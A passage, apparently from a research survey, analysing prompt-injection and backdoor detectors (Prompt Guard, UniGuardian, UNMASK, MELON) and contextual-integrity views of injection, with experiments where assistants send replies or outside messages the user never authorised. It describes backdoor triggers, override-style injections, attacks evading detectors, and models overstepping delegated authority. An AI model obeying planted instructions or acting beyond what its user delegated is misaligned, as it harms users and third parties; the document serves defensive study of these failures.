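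| False positive rate | Attacks caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 88 | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 65 | 1,000 | 6.1% |
| 0.05% | 48 | 500 | 8.7% |

At the strictest setting, more than half of the attacks get through and over 90% of the flags are still wrong. A detector that catches 90% of attacks would need a false positive rate of about 0.009% for half of its flags to be correct. Such a low rate is difficult to measure reliably, because a test on 24,000 benign prompts would produce only about two false alarms.

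The rate of 100 in a million is only an illustration, and an application that reads email from strangers may face many more attacks than a private chatbot. What happens to flagged prompts also matters. Blocking 10,000 harmless requests would annoy a lot of people, but checking them a second time might be little trouble. If PromptArmor rechecked all the prompts flagged in the first example and performed as well as it did on PromptSleuth's easier set, about 87 attacks and 67 false alarms would remain, so more than half of the final flags would be correct. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because both may well flag the same harmless prompts.

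### No detector is best on every kind of prompt

A detector's error rates also depend on the prompts it has to judge. In May 2026, Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, compared four ways of detecting attacks from text:

- Lexical detectors use the frequencies of words and word pairs.
- Semantic detectors convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then apply a simple classifier.
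- Structural detectors use handwritten rules, adding points when a prompt tries to override earlier instructions, imitate a system message or give the model a new role.
- Transformer detectors are small language models fine-tuned on labelled prompts, like Prompt Guard. The study used two, RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

Akinrele and Gowda tested the structural rules only in combination with other detectors. They trained each detector on 694 prompts and tested it on four sets. The first set resembled the training data. The second mixed harmful requests with ordinary instructions. The third mixed injections with "hard negatives", benign prompts that contain suspicious words such as "ignore". The fourth was a standard collection of injections and benign prompts. The detection rates at a 1% false positive rate, averaged over three training runs, were:

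| Detector | Similar to training data | Harmful requests | Injections and hard negatives | Standard injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 27.6% | 11.1% | 23.2% | 3.8% |
| Semantic | 50.8% | 18.7% | 1.4% | 6.3% |
| RoBERTa | 55.1% | 43.6% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| RoBERTa with structural rules | 56.3% | 45.6% | 27.9% | 11.8% |
| DeBERTa | 74.4% | 33.7% | 35.2% | 9.8% |

DeBERTa was best on two sets and RoBERTa with structural rules on the other two. The ranking also depended on the measure. On the hard negatives, the simple lexical detector had the best macro-F1, which weights performance on attacks and benign prompts equally at one chosen threshold. It scored 0.81, against 0.73 for DeBERTa, but DeBERTa caught more attacks when false positives were limited to 1%. Akinrele and Gowda suggest that word frequencies worked well there because many of the injections openly told the model to disregard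 its instructions.

The standard injections were hard for every detector in the table to catch. Even at a 10% false positive rate, the best detector caught only 48% of them. LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf product, caught 33% at a 5% false positive rate, slightly more than any detector in the table at that rate. But on the set with hard negatives, LLM Guard caught 0.3% of the attacks at a 5% false positive rate and none at 1%.

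Some of the differences may be due to chance. The first test set contained only 40 benign prompts, so a 1% limit on false alarms allowed none. The set with hard negatives contained 339, which allowed three. DeBERTa's detection rate with the hard negatives had a standard deviation of 19 points across the three runs. The training set was also far smaller than PromptShield's, and it mixed harmful requests with injections, which can have little in common.

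The practical advice is still sensible. An application that reads outside documents needs a detector that does well on injections, while jailbreaks may matter more for a public chatbot. Akinrele and Gowda also recommend testing detectors separately on short prompts and on benign prompts that look suspicious, because good average results can hide failures on both. The structural rules improved detection only in some settings, but an operator can use them to see exactly why the software flagged a prompt.

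### A layer of defence

The developers of these detectors make fairly modest claims for them. Meta presents Prompt Guard 2 as an "additional layer of defense" against common attacks, and warns that attackers may design prompts to get past it. In its developer guide, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta recommends further training on each application's own data. Jacob and colleagues likewise call detectors a complementary defence, and expect PromptShield to get worse as attacks change unless somebody keeps updating it.

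A flag is a reason to look more closely at a prompt, or to limit what the model may do with it. It is weak evidence that somebody intended harm, and a prompt without a flag may still be unsafe.

Better training data may not remove all the errors, because harmless documents also contain instructions. A recipe tells the reader to heat the oven, and a colleague's email may ask for a reply by Friday. *PIShield* (2025), which introduces a detector based on a model's internal activity, acknowledges that such instructions can cause false positives and that the line between them and injections is often ambiguous. Meta's first Prompt Guard had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow unintended instructions, but Meta found the category too broad to be useful and dropped it. Prompt Guard 2 is therefore not meant to catch an email that asks an assistant to forward a file but doesn't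 try to override anything.

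## The view that the model's reaction gives the attack away

An email that politely asks an assistant to forward a file may contain nothing that a text detector would flag. But if the assistant obeys, the email has changed the model's behaviour, and software can measure that change. Some detectors therefore examine the model's output instead of the prompt's wording. They alter the prompt slightly, run the model again and measure how much the answer changes.

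The most ambitious of these is UniGuardian, which Lin and colleagues posted in February 2025. It groups all three kinds of attack together as "prompt trigger attacks". If this grouping is right, a single test could catch all three without training examples or advance knowledge of the attack, because even a newly worded attack has to affect the model to do harm.

### Two forerunners

In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) detected poisoned inputs to text classifiers by adding a word to each input. Their method relies on a backdoor trigger overriding the text around it. Even when they inserted a trigger among random words, the tampered classifier gave the attacker's label more than 99% of the time. They took a rare word and adjusted the numbers that represent it inside the model until adding it lowered the model's confidence on clean inputs by a set amount, such as 0.1. Adding the same word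 to a poisoned input hardly changes the model's confidence, because the trigger overrides it, so RAP flags inputs on which confidence drops too little.

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, dealt with adversarial triggers that jailbreak chatbots. These strings turned out to be brittle. On two open models, changing 10% of a string's characters could reduce its success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the model's answers break the rules. It then returns an answer from the winning side. If a random change disarms the attack with probability α and N copies vote, the defence succeeds with probability

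Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 to N.

With α = 0.8 and ten copies, that is 99.4%.

When the input is changed slightly, RAP treats a steady answer as a sign of an attack, while SmoothLLM relies on the attack tending to fail. The two approaches are compatible because RAP leaves the trigger intact and SmoothLLM damages it by changing characters. UniGuardian also tries to damage the trigger, but by masking whole words.

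### How UniGuardian scores a prompt

The procedure has five steps:

1. The model answers the prompt as usual. Call this the base answer, and let k be its length in tokens.
2. The software makes n copies of the prompt and hides m randomly chosen words in each, putting a mask token in place of each word. By default, n = 2 × length and m = max(1, length^0.3), where the length is that of the prompt.
3. The model reads each masked copy followed by the base answer. At every position in the answer, the software records the logits, which are the raw scores the model gives to each possible next token. This measures how well the old answer still fits the damaged prompt.
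4. The software compares those logits with the ones from the undamaged prompt. For copy i,

   Sᵢ = (1/k) · Σⱼ (σ(Lᵢ,ⱼ) − σ(L_b,ⱼ))²,

   where Lᵢ,ⱼ are the logits for the j-th token of the answer given copy i, and L_b,ⱼ are those given the original prompt. The sigmoid function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) squeezes each logit into the range from 0 to 1.
5. It converts the n values of S into z-scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The largest z-score is the prompt's suspicion score.

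For a 118-word prompt, the method makes 236 copies and hides four words in each. If the trigger is one word, the chance that at least one copy hides it is 1 − (1 − 4/118)²³⁶, or about 99.97%. Hiding more words per copy would raise that chance but could destroy the meaning of the request. Lin and colleagues got the best results with an exponent between 0.2 and 0.4.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that a tampered model refuses any request containing "cf". It receives "Please summarise this cf report for the board", and later the same request with "short" in place of "cf". To keep the example small, each copy hides one word and each word is hidden once. The values of S might be:

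| Hidden word | Please | summarise | this | cf or short | report | for | the | board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request with "cf" | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Request with "short" | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

In the first row the mean is 0.079 and the standard deviation is 0.160, so the z-score for hiding "cf" is (0.50 − 0.079)/0.160, or 2.6. In the second row the mean is 0.024 and the standard deviation is 0.014, and the largest value, for "report", has a z-score of 1.9. A threshold of 2.2 would flag the first request and pass the second.

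The z-scores make prompts comparable but discard the absolute size of the shift, so multiplying every number in a row by ten would leave its suspicion score unchanged.

Lin and colleagues report suspicion scores above 4,000 for some backdoored prompts, but no z-score among n numbers can exceed √(n − 1). That limit is about 2.6 for eight copies and 15 for 236, and a score of 4,000 would require about 16 million copies. Their software must standardise the values in some way that the description omits, so anyone who builds the detector from the description may get different results.

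### The cost of all those copies

Scoring the masked copies after the model has answered would make users wait, so UniGuardian uses a "single-forward strategy" that computes the score while the model generates its answer, and both finish together. It stacks the original prompt and its masked copies as rows of one batch, and the model predicts the next token for every row. UniGuardian records how far each masked row's logits differ from the original's. It then discards the masked rows' predictions and appends the original row's token to every row, so that all rows continue with the same answer.

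This reduced the time per prompt by 60% to 87% in four tests. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the time for a set of injections fell from 43 seconds to 15. But the amount of computation stays about the same, because the model still has to process every copy, and a 1,235-word jailbreak needs 2,470 copies. The first version of Prompt Guard, which reads only the text, took less than two seconds per prompt in the same comparison.

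The detector also can't finish scoring an answer until the model has finished writing it, so an application that displays the answer as it is written could show part of a hijacked answer before the detector flags it. The method needs the model's logits, so it suits companies that run their own models but not customers who receive only text.

### What the proof assumes

Lin and colleagues support the method with a mathematical claim, Proposition 1. According to the proposition, hiding a few words of a poisoned prompt that include part of the trigger lowers the probability of the attacker's target answer much more than hiding the same number of words that include none of it.

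The first version stated this without conditions. Its proof was that the answer must depend heavily on the trigger because the attacker had optimised the trigger or the model to produce the target. This doesn't follow, because optimisation can make an answer likely without making every word of the trigger necessary. The revised version acknowledges this and adds an assumption.

Let F be the model's loss on the target answer, which is higher when the answer is less likely, written as a function of the logits Z. Let Z₀ be the logits with nothing hidden, Δₜ the change in them when part of the trigger is hidden, and Δₓ the change when other words are hidden. If the gradient of F changes at a rate of at most H, then for either change Δ,

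F(Z₀ + Δ) = F(Z₀) + ⟨∇F(Z₀), Δ⟩ + R, where |R| ≤ (H/2)·‖Δ‖².

The middle term is a straight-line estimate of the damage, and R is the error in that estimate. The added assumption is that, for some γ > 0,

⟨∇F(Z₀), Δₜ − Δₓ⟩ ≥ γ + (H/2)·(‖Δₜ‖² + ‖Δₓ‖²).

Subtracting one expansion from the other, and allowing for the worst possible errors, gives

F(Z₀ + Δₜ) − F(Z₀ + Δₓ) ≥ γ.

The proof assumes that the estimated damage from hiding the trigger exceeds that from hiding other words by enough to cover any error in the estimates. It concludes that hiding the trigger actually does more damage. The algebra is sound, but the assumption already contains nearly all of the conclusion, and only experiments can show how often real attacks satisfy that assumption.

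Two steps from the proposition to a working detector are also unproven. First, clean prompts must stay stable when the detector hides words, which the revised version describes as an intuition that smoothness alone doesn't establish. Second, the detector measures S, not the loss. Adding the same constant to every logit would change S but not the model's probabilities or its loss.

### What the tests found

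The tests used four open models with about 3, 8, 32 and 70 billion parameters. Two of the five injection tests used public collections of injections and jailbreaks. For the other three, Lin and colleagues used film reviews, open questions and text messages, and added an instruction to half of them to ignore the task and write an apology letter. The backdoor tests used two triggers, "cf" and a harmless four-word sentence. For the adversarial tests, they added sentiment tags to film reviews and to short texts expressing joy or sadness, though these tags may not count as attacks.

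| Attack | Test | Models | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Collection of injections | All four | 0.75–0.77 |
| Injection | Collection of jailbreaks | All four | 0.83–0.87 |
| Injection | Film reviews | All four | 0.78–0.81 |
| Injection | Open questions | All four | 0.81–0.90 |
| Injection | Text messages | All four | 0.80–0.85 |
| Backdoor | Trigger "cf" | Two tampered 8B models | 0.94–0.999 |
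| Backdoor | Four-word sentence | Two tampered 8B models | 0.96–0.998 |
| Adversarial | Tags on film reviews | 32B and 70B | 0.80–0.81 |
| Adversarial | Tags on emotional texts | 32B and 70B | 0.75–0.77 |

The backdoor results are excellent and the others are moderate. If the scores of benign and poisoned prompts followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 would catch 83% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, and one with an AUROC of 0.80 would catch 13%. The real curves will have other shapes, but an AUROC of 0.80 is unlikely to be enough for a filter that has to let nearly all benign prompts through.

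The difference makes sense because training a backdoor into a model teaches it to depend on one specific cue, so hiding that cue has a drastic effect. Nobody trained the model to depend on an injected sentence in that way.

These figures cover only attacks that worked. Lin and colleagues used a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, to check most of the answers for the attack's intended result, and removed the failures before calculating anything. They also dropped the sentiment tags from tests on smaller models and other datasets, where fewer than 1% succeeded. This is reasonable for a detector of successful attacks, but the AUROC doesn't measure how well UniGuardian would recognise attempted attacks in general.

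UniGuardian had the best AUROC in most of the comparisons, although the paper says it did so "consistently". SmoothLLM did better on film reviews with the 3B model (0.86 against 0.80) and on open questions with the 8B model (0.86 against 0.84). On jailbreaks of the 70B model, asking a language model to judge the prompt scored 0.84, compared with 0.83 for UniGuardian. RAP scored between 0.42 and 0.61 on injections, and ran out of memory on the two larger models.

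Some of the rival detectors were also at a disadvantage. If a detector outputs only yes or no, its AUROC is the average of its detection rate and the share of benign prompts it passes. Prompt Guard 1 scored 0.50 to 0.57 on injections here, though it had reached 0.874 in Jacob and colleagues' tests. The datasets differ, but reducing its graded score to a yes or no could account for some of the drop.

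### The judge that may have been backdoored

In the backdoor tests, the strongest competing method was usually to ask a language model whether it would allow the prompt to go to a chatbot. This method scored between 0.76 and 0.96 on backdoors and between 0.58 and 0.87 on injections. The higher backdoor scores are surprising, because a trigger like "cf" gives the model very little evidence of an attack.

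The appendix suggests an explanation. Lin and colleagues name no separate judge and refer only to "the LLM", and the judge's running time rises with the size of the model under attack. So the model under attack probably judged its own prompts. In the backdoor tests, the judge would then have been the tampered model. Its instructions included the suspect prompt, so the trigger in that prompt could have set off the planted refusal. Any answer other than "yes" counted as a verdict of malicious, so a refusal would have too.

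If this is what happened, the attack worked on the judge, and the scoring rewarded the result even though the judge hadn't recognised the attack. Even a clean judge would have had an unusual advantage, because its instructions also included the model's answer, and an apology in reply to an ordinary film review is a strong clue. These scores therefore can't show that a language model can spot a backdoor trigger by reading the prompt.

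### Length as a possible clue

Three of the injection tests add a 17-word instruction, so the poisoned prompts were longer than the clean ones. UniGuardian makes more masked copies of a longer prompt, and the largest z-score tends to be higher by chance alone when there are more scores.

The results for perplexity suggest that this could matter. On those three datasets, a detector based on ONION had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.28, so it usually rated the clean prompts as more suspicious. This may be because deleting one word changes the average less in a longer text. Reversing its ranking would give 0.72 to 0.79, not far below UniGuardian's 0.78 to 0.90. A test with clean prompts of the same length as the poisoned ones would show how much of UniGuardian's performance comes from detecting the attack itself.

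Length might also help explain two odd results. UniGuardian's best score outside the backdoor tests was between 0.96 and 0.99, on jailbreaks that people had written in ordinary prose. These prompts have no trigger word, so the theory gives no reason to expect such a high score. When a program called AdvPrompter rewrote harmful requests in fluent language, UniGuardian's AUROC was only 0.67, while the language-model judge scored 0.81. Lin and colleagues don't describe the benign prompts in the test with human jailbreaks. If those were much shorter than the jailbreaks, the detector may have been responding partly to length.

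### When hiding words is uninformative

Lin and colleagues discuss paraphrase more openly than any other limitation. If the whole prompt carries the attack, through its style or framing, then no small group of words is responsible and hiding four words changes little. They say that large-scale rewriting weakens the signal, and that UniGuardian is not designed for attacks that use the style of an entire prompt. They recommend combining it with a classifier for harmful content.

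The test still works when either of two triggers can activate a backdoor, although hiding one leaves the other in place, which should cause a similar problem. Lin and colleagues tested this with poisoned prompts that contained "cf", "bb" or both, in equal numbers, and the AUROC was still between 0.98 and 0.998. If the prompts with both triggers had looked just like clean ones, the AUROC could hardly have exceeded 0.83. Random masks would rarely hide both triggers at once, so hiding one must have shifted the logits noticeably even when the other could still force a refusal. The researchers left out backdoors with three or more triggers as impractical, because the model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from about 68% to below 56%. That reason doesn't apply to injections, because repeating an instruction in different words doesn't damage the model.

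A long trigger is a problem for the statistical test. Under the definition of a prompt trigger attack in the paper's first version, removing any word of the trigger disarms the attack. If a 50-word prompt contains a 17-word injected instruction and each copy hides three words at random, about 72% of the copies will lose part of the instruction. By that definition, all of those copies would be disarmed, and because they are the majority, none of them would stand out. Their z-scores would be about 0.6, lower than the largest score in the clean example above. The test works only when a few words of the attack matter far more than the rest. This is more true of a backdoor with a rare trigger word than of an injected sentence, which may be another reason for the gap in the results.

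Benign prompts can fit this pattern too. In the question "In one word, what is Peru's capital city?", hiding "Peru's" makes the answer a guess, and hiding most of the other words changes nothing. Its eight values of S could match those of the "cf" request exactly, giving the same suspicion score of 2.6. Similarly, in a request that ends with "answer in French", the word "French" affects every token of the reply. These words have a large and sudden effect because the user wants them to, and such requests are common.

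### Telling a trigger from an important word

In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied models that write an answer by filling in many blanks at once instead of producing one token after another. They measured the influence of each word in a prompt by hiding it and calculating how far the predicted answer changed. In one test on a model with a backdoor that inserts content chosen by the attacker, influence alone had an AUROC of 0.503, no better than guessing.

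Their detector, UNMASK, therefore adds a second measurement. A diffusion model can also predict the hidden word itself. Let c be the probability it gives that word when the rest of the prompt is visible, and m the probability when the whole prompt is hidden. Then

independence = m / (m + c), and suspicion = influence × independence.

To use invented numbers again, the words around "Peru's" might raise its probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, because the question needs a place name. That would give "Peru's" an independence of about 0.01. The words around "cf" might lower its probability from 0.0001 to 0.00005, for an independence of 0.67. If both words had equal influence, "cf" would be nearly 70 times as suspicious as "Peru's".

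In the test where influence alone had failed, the product of the two had an AUROC of 0.994. Across 40 backdoored models, Wang and colleagues detected 99.3% of prompts with triggers at a false positive rate of 5%. The best of seven older methods that they adapted detected 54.8% at the same rate. A 5% false positive rate would still mean 50,000 false alarms per million benign prompts.

The UNMASK paper also tests an attacker who knows about the defence and trains the backdoor to have less influence where UNMASK measures it. As the penalty on influence increased, the backdoor's success rate fell from 82% to 6%. This is one experiment on one model, but it supports the reaction view's central claim that an attacker can't easily remove an attack's influence and keep the attack working.

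The independence score, however, goes back to examining the text, since it measures how well a word fits its surroundings, much as ONION does. It probably wouldn't help much with a fluent injection, in which every word fits the sentence around it. UNMASK also doesn't transfer directly to most chatbots, because they predict text from left to right and can't fill in a blank using the words on both sides.

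Another way to detect injections is to compare how much different parts of the prompt influence the model. *MELON* (2025) describes a defence for AI agents, which are models that take actions such as sending email. The software runs the agent a second time with the same fetched data but a neutral task in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the user's request can't be the reason, so an instruction in the data probably is. For an injection to succeed, an untrusted passage has to influence the action more than the user's request does. *CausalArmor* (2026) tests for this by removing the request and each untrusted passage in turn to see which one the action depends on.

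Both methods handle "answer in French" correctly, because the user's words are supposed to influence the answer. Unlike UniGuardian, they require the user's words to be identified. They also cover fewer kinds of attack. For example, if the user unknowingly types a backdoor trigger, MELON removes it with the rest of the request, and the second run looks normal.

### Poisoned or steered

In the abstract they posted in February 2025, Lin and colleagues asked, "Can we determine if a prompt is benign or poisoned?" In the current abstract, they ask whether "a hidden trigger is steering the model's behavior" and limit their claim to attacks that have been successfully activated. Their method has hardly changed, but the new question suits it much better.

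A prompt that contains an injection is still poisoned if a company switches to a model that resists injections, even though the injection no longer steers the answer. *DriftNet* (2026), which presents a detector for the recorded actions of AI agents, similarly distinguishes an attack's presence in the record from its effect on the agent's behaviour, because an agent may notice a planted instruction and refuse to follow it.

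When an injection fails, there is little or no reaction to measure, so UniGuardian should give the prompt a low score. This suits an operator who wants to prevent harm without blocking documents that merely discuss injections, but is less useful to one who wants to know about attackers. Someone who tries fifty wordings before one works might look like an ordinary user for the first forty-nine, although a text detector could have flagged several of those attempts.

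## The view that the answer depends on facts outside the text

Suppose an AI assistant handles a manager's email, and a message asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The assistant should process the refund if the approval is real, but the same message is an attack if the sender made the approval up. We can't tell which it is by watching the assistant's reaction, because the message can influence the assistant just as much in both cases.

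*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) uses a refund request like this one to argue that prompt injection is a failure of judgement about context. Many defences try to stop models from following instructions in outside text, but an assistant is often supposed to follow them. Some agents, for example, load "skill" files that explain how to do a task. A defence that cut off all outside influence would block the genuine refund as well as the false one.

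Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, had reached a similar view in March. Their example is an instruction to delete a file with a certain ID number, which could be part of a clean-up the user wants or an attempt to destroy data. They describe security as a relation between an action and its context. To check an action fully, a defence would need information about which text led to it, where that text came from, what the user wanted and who may see the data involved.

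OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives a practical reason for this view. The most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the tricks people play on each other. Recognising one is as hard for a filter as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the context needed to check it.

The facts needed to judge a suspicious message may be elsewhere in the prompt or outside it. The assistant can read the user's own request, for example, because it is in the prompt. But the prompt may not include whether the head of department approved a refund, and then even a perfect reader of the prompt couldn't know.

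### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian take their account of context from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. According to the theory, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on the norms of the setting as well as the information itself. For example, a doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer.

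A norm of this kind has five parameters: the sender, the receiver, the subject (the person whose information it is), the information type and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information may pass, such as consent or a legal duty). Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from disclosures to actions in general. They treat an action as a flow that starts with whoever asked for it, passes through the assistant and ends with whoever it affects.

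Their main example is an email from Olivia Sanchez, who works in a contracts department. She attaches a revised supplier agreement and writes that the draft is ready for sign-off. The user's assistant can read the email and send a reply. The five parameters then raise these questions:

| Parameter | Question for an email assistant | In Olivia's email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who is really making the request? | Olivia, if the email is genuine |
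| Receiver | Who will get what the assistant sends? | Olivia |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The user's, and those of the companies in the contract |
| Information type | What would the assistant disclose or do? | Confirm that the user has received the draft |
| Transmission principle | On what authority would it act? | Whatever the user has delegated to it |

Even an assistant that answers all five correctly may still have to judge whether the action is legitimate. Under Nissenbaum's theory, people can question a norm by asking how it affects their interests, whether it fits their ethical and political values, and whether it serves the purpose of the setting. An assistant faces a version of this question when a sender asks it to confirm a meeting because an important client is tired of waiting and may leave. Confirming helps the user if this is true, but the sender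 may have invented the client's impatience to trick the assistant into confirming.

This framework can also describe older attacks. Text disguised as a system message supplies a false sender, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian classify an order to ignore earlier instructions as a false transmission principle. The second description fits less well, because such an order need not include a claim that anyone authorised it.

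### Two versions of the contract email

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used a language model to write 4,200 pairs of emails, with the two emails in each pair differing only in one clause. In one version of her email, Olivia writes that the company's contracting rules already allow the assistant to send acknowledgements. In the neutral version, she writes that an automated reply from the assistant would be fine. Neither version contains the stock phrases of prompt injection.

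The researchers combined each email with two possible requests from the user. In the restrictive one, the user is going into meetings and wants a summary of the pending legal email. In the permissive one, the user wants the assistant to go through the legal email and confirm receipt of finalised contracts. This is the behaviour that the researchers count as right:

| User's request | Olivia invites an automated reply | Olivia claims that the rules allow one |
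|---|---|---|
| Summarise my legal email | Don't send | Don't send |
| Confirm receipt of contracts | Send | Send |

The right answer depends only on what the user delegated, not on the clause. Every email appears in two cases, one where sending is right and one where it is wrong. A detector given only the email must assign it the same score in both, so its AUROC for detecting the cases where sending is wrong is exactly 0.5.

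In their test of detectors, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured whether a classifier could tell the two versions apart. They counted the claims of authority as attacks and the neutral emails as benign. Over all 8,400 emails, the AUROC was 0.43 for the first Prompt Guard and 0.59 for Prompt Guard 2, both close to what guessing would give.

### What the classifiers could have known

These scores are weaker evidence than they look. The classifiers received the emails but not the user's request, so they could not determine whether the user had authorised a reply. They were also built for a different task. Neither version of Olivia's email contains an attempt to override earlier instructions, so both are benign by Meta's definition for Prompt Guard 2, and an AUROC near 0.5 is roughly what one would expect.

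The first Prompt Guard had an "injection" label, which Meta later dropped. According to *Prompt Guard 86M*, the label covered commands that seem out of place and instructions directed at a language model. Inviting the assistant to reply is arguably closer to an instruction than stating company rules is, which may be why the older classifier tended to rate the neutral emails as slightly more suspicious.

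A classifier trained on these pairs would probably separate them well. Both versions contain words such as "assistant" by design, but the attacks still had to claim or imply that somebody had already given permission, so phrases about policies and prior approval would be a strong clue. The experiment shows only that two existing classifiers didn't distinguish the two kinds of email, not that they are indistinguishable.

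But a classifier that learned this clue would detect claims of authority, whether or not they were true. Such claims are common in offices, and many are true. In the experiment, they are all false because the researchers decided they would be. A company that really had such a contracting rule could receive Olivia's email word for word, and a filter that blocked it would block an accurate message.

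### How the assistants behaved

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also gave the emails to two assistants that did see the user's request. One was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The other was a version of the same model hardened with SecAlign, the training method that had stopped nearly all ordinary injections in Chen and colleagues' tests. The assistants sent a reply in this share of cases:

| Model | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, claim of authority | Replies authorised, neutral email | Replies authorised, claim of authority |
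|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign version | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

When the user wanted only a summary, the model should never have sent a reply. Llama sent one about half the time, and the version hardened with SecAlign sent one much more often. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training may have taught the model to resist only text that looks like an injection. They also suggest that the training may have assumed that outside text should never lead to any action, which conflicts with a system prompt that sometimes allows it.

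The claim of authority contributed little to these failures, raising the send rate by 4.2 percentage points for Llama and 3.1 for the SecAlign version. The user's request changed the rate much more, by 44 to 48 points for Llama and 12 to 15 for the SecAlign version. The models would have sent most of the unwanted replies without any attack, because they tended to treat a request for a summary as permission to reply.

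The system prompt may have encouraged the "wrong" replies to neutral emails. It told the assistant to send an email directly when appropriate, without writing a draft or asking the user, and listed ordinary communication norms among the things that could make sending appropriate. Confirming receipt of a document when a colleague has invited an automated reply is arguably normal office behaviour, so some of these replies may have followed from a reasonable reading of the instructions.

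Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied without authorisation to fewer than 1% of a sample of 150 of these emails, but in 96.7% of the same scenarios when an attacking model could keep revising the email. A low failure rate on a fixed set of emails therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will resist an attacker who keeps trying.

Hardening also reduced how often the model reported attacks. In a separate test, the researchers used about 4,300 injections that people had written for a public contest, and asked both models to summarise the emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent an email, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and the SecAlign version flagged 54.6%. An operator who relies on such warnings might prefer the model without the extra training.

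### Working out what the user delegated

Olivia's case is simple because the user's two requests are clear. In practice, people delegate in casual language and rarely say what they are leaving out, so an assistant has to infer the limits, and its history with the user can help.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with 300 conversations about email, software, project management and finance. In each one, the user lets the assistant handle a certain type of request from a certain colleague. The colleague makes one, three, five or ten requests of that type, which the assistant carries out, and then makes a request of a different type. In one finance example, the user has told the assistant to pull standard reports for a colleague. When the colleague later asks it to approve an expense, the assistant should check with the user first.

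The researchers ran each conversation with and without the middle part. The models carried out the final request in this share of cases:

| Model | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

History reduced the rate by about three quarters for Claude, a third for GPT-5.4 and a quarter for Gemini. The models still carried out 93% to 94% of legitimate requests, so they hadn't just become reluctant to act in longer conversations. The scenarios were designed to reveal the opposite effect. The instructions for generating them describe the worry that an assistant that has acted alone many times will start to take liberties. The assistant refused nothing in the earlier exchanges, so the models apparently inferred a limit from the kinds of request it had accepted.

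Some of the labels are debatable. In one conversation, a campaign manager called Noah tells the assistant that it can "make or update tasks" when his colleague Lena asks. Lena at first asks it only to create tasks or change their status, then asks it to mark a task as high priority. The researchers count compliance with that last request as an error, but many people would call a change of priority an update. In 82 of the 300 conversations, the final request is, like this one, about as risky as the delegated ones. The other 218 end with requests for riskier actions, such as deleting files or impersonating the user.

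History can also mislead an assistant. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that an attacker who takes part in the early exchanges could shape the assistant's idea of what is normal.

A single message may contain two requests that need different answers. In another of their tests, a lawyer lets the assistant log status updates for the firm's paralegals. A paralegal asks it to update a case record and, in the same email, to tell an outside law firm that the company accepts a contract clause. The assistant should only update the record. Across 100 scenarios of this kind, GPT-5.2 sent the unauthorised outside message in 65%, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added a sentence saying that outside communication needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two, although the emails hadn't changed.

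### Who has the authority to decide

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, Amazon, November 2026) avoids much of this ambiguity by having the user state who decides. It defines an indirect injection as content planted to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. This extends the usual idea of authority to claims as well as instructions.

In one of their cases, the user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and base the refund on the platform's order record. The record allows a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence lists $1,074.99. This is an injection under their definition, whether the buyer demands the higher amount or just states that it is the authorised total. If the user had asked only why the buyer wanted a refund, a false story about damage would be misinformation, because the buyer is the right source for that answer.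 Detecting the false story would take independent evidence.

Zhang and colleagues tested five models on 90 such cases. Without any defence, between 11.1% and 23.2% of the attacks succeeded. They also examined how two of the models resisted, and found that these models cited the source the user had named about 99% of the time. So models can use this kind of context when the user provides it.

Attacks were harder to recognise from their content when they contained no obvious instruction. On the same two models, a defence that deletes suspicious text completely removed 78% to 85% of the attacks that told the agent what outcome to pursue, but only 26% to 34% of those that misstated a fact or misinterpreted a record.

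People also sometimes find it hard to decide who has authority. Two annotators checked 111 draft cases against the parts of the definition. They agreed 98.2% of the time on whether the outcome would be harmful, but only 84.7% of the time on whether the user's request settled the disputed decision in a way that contradicted the attack.

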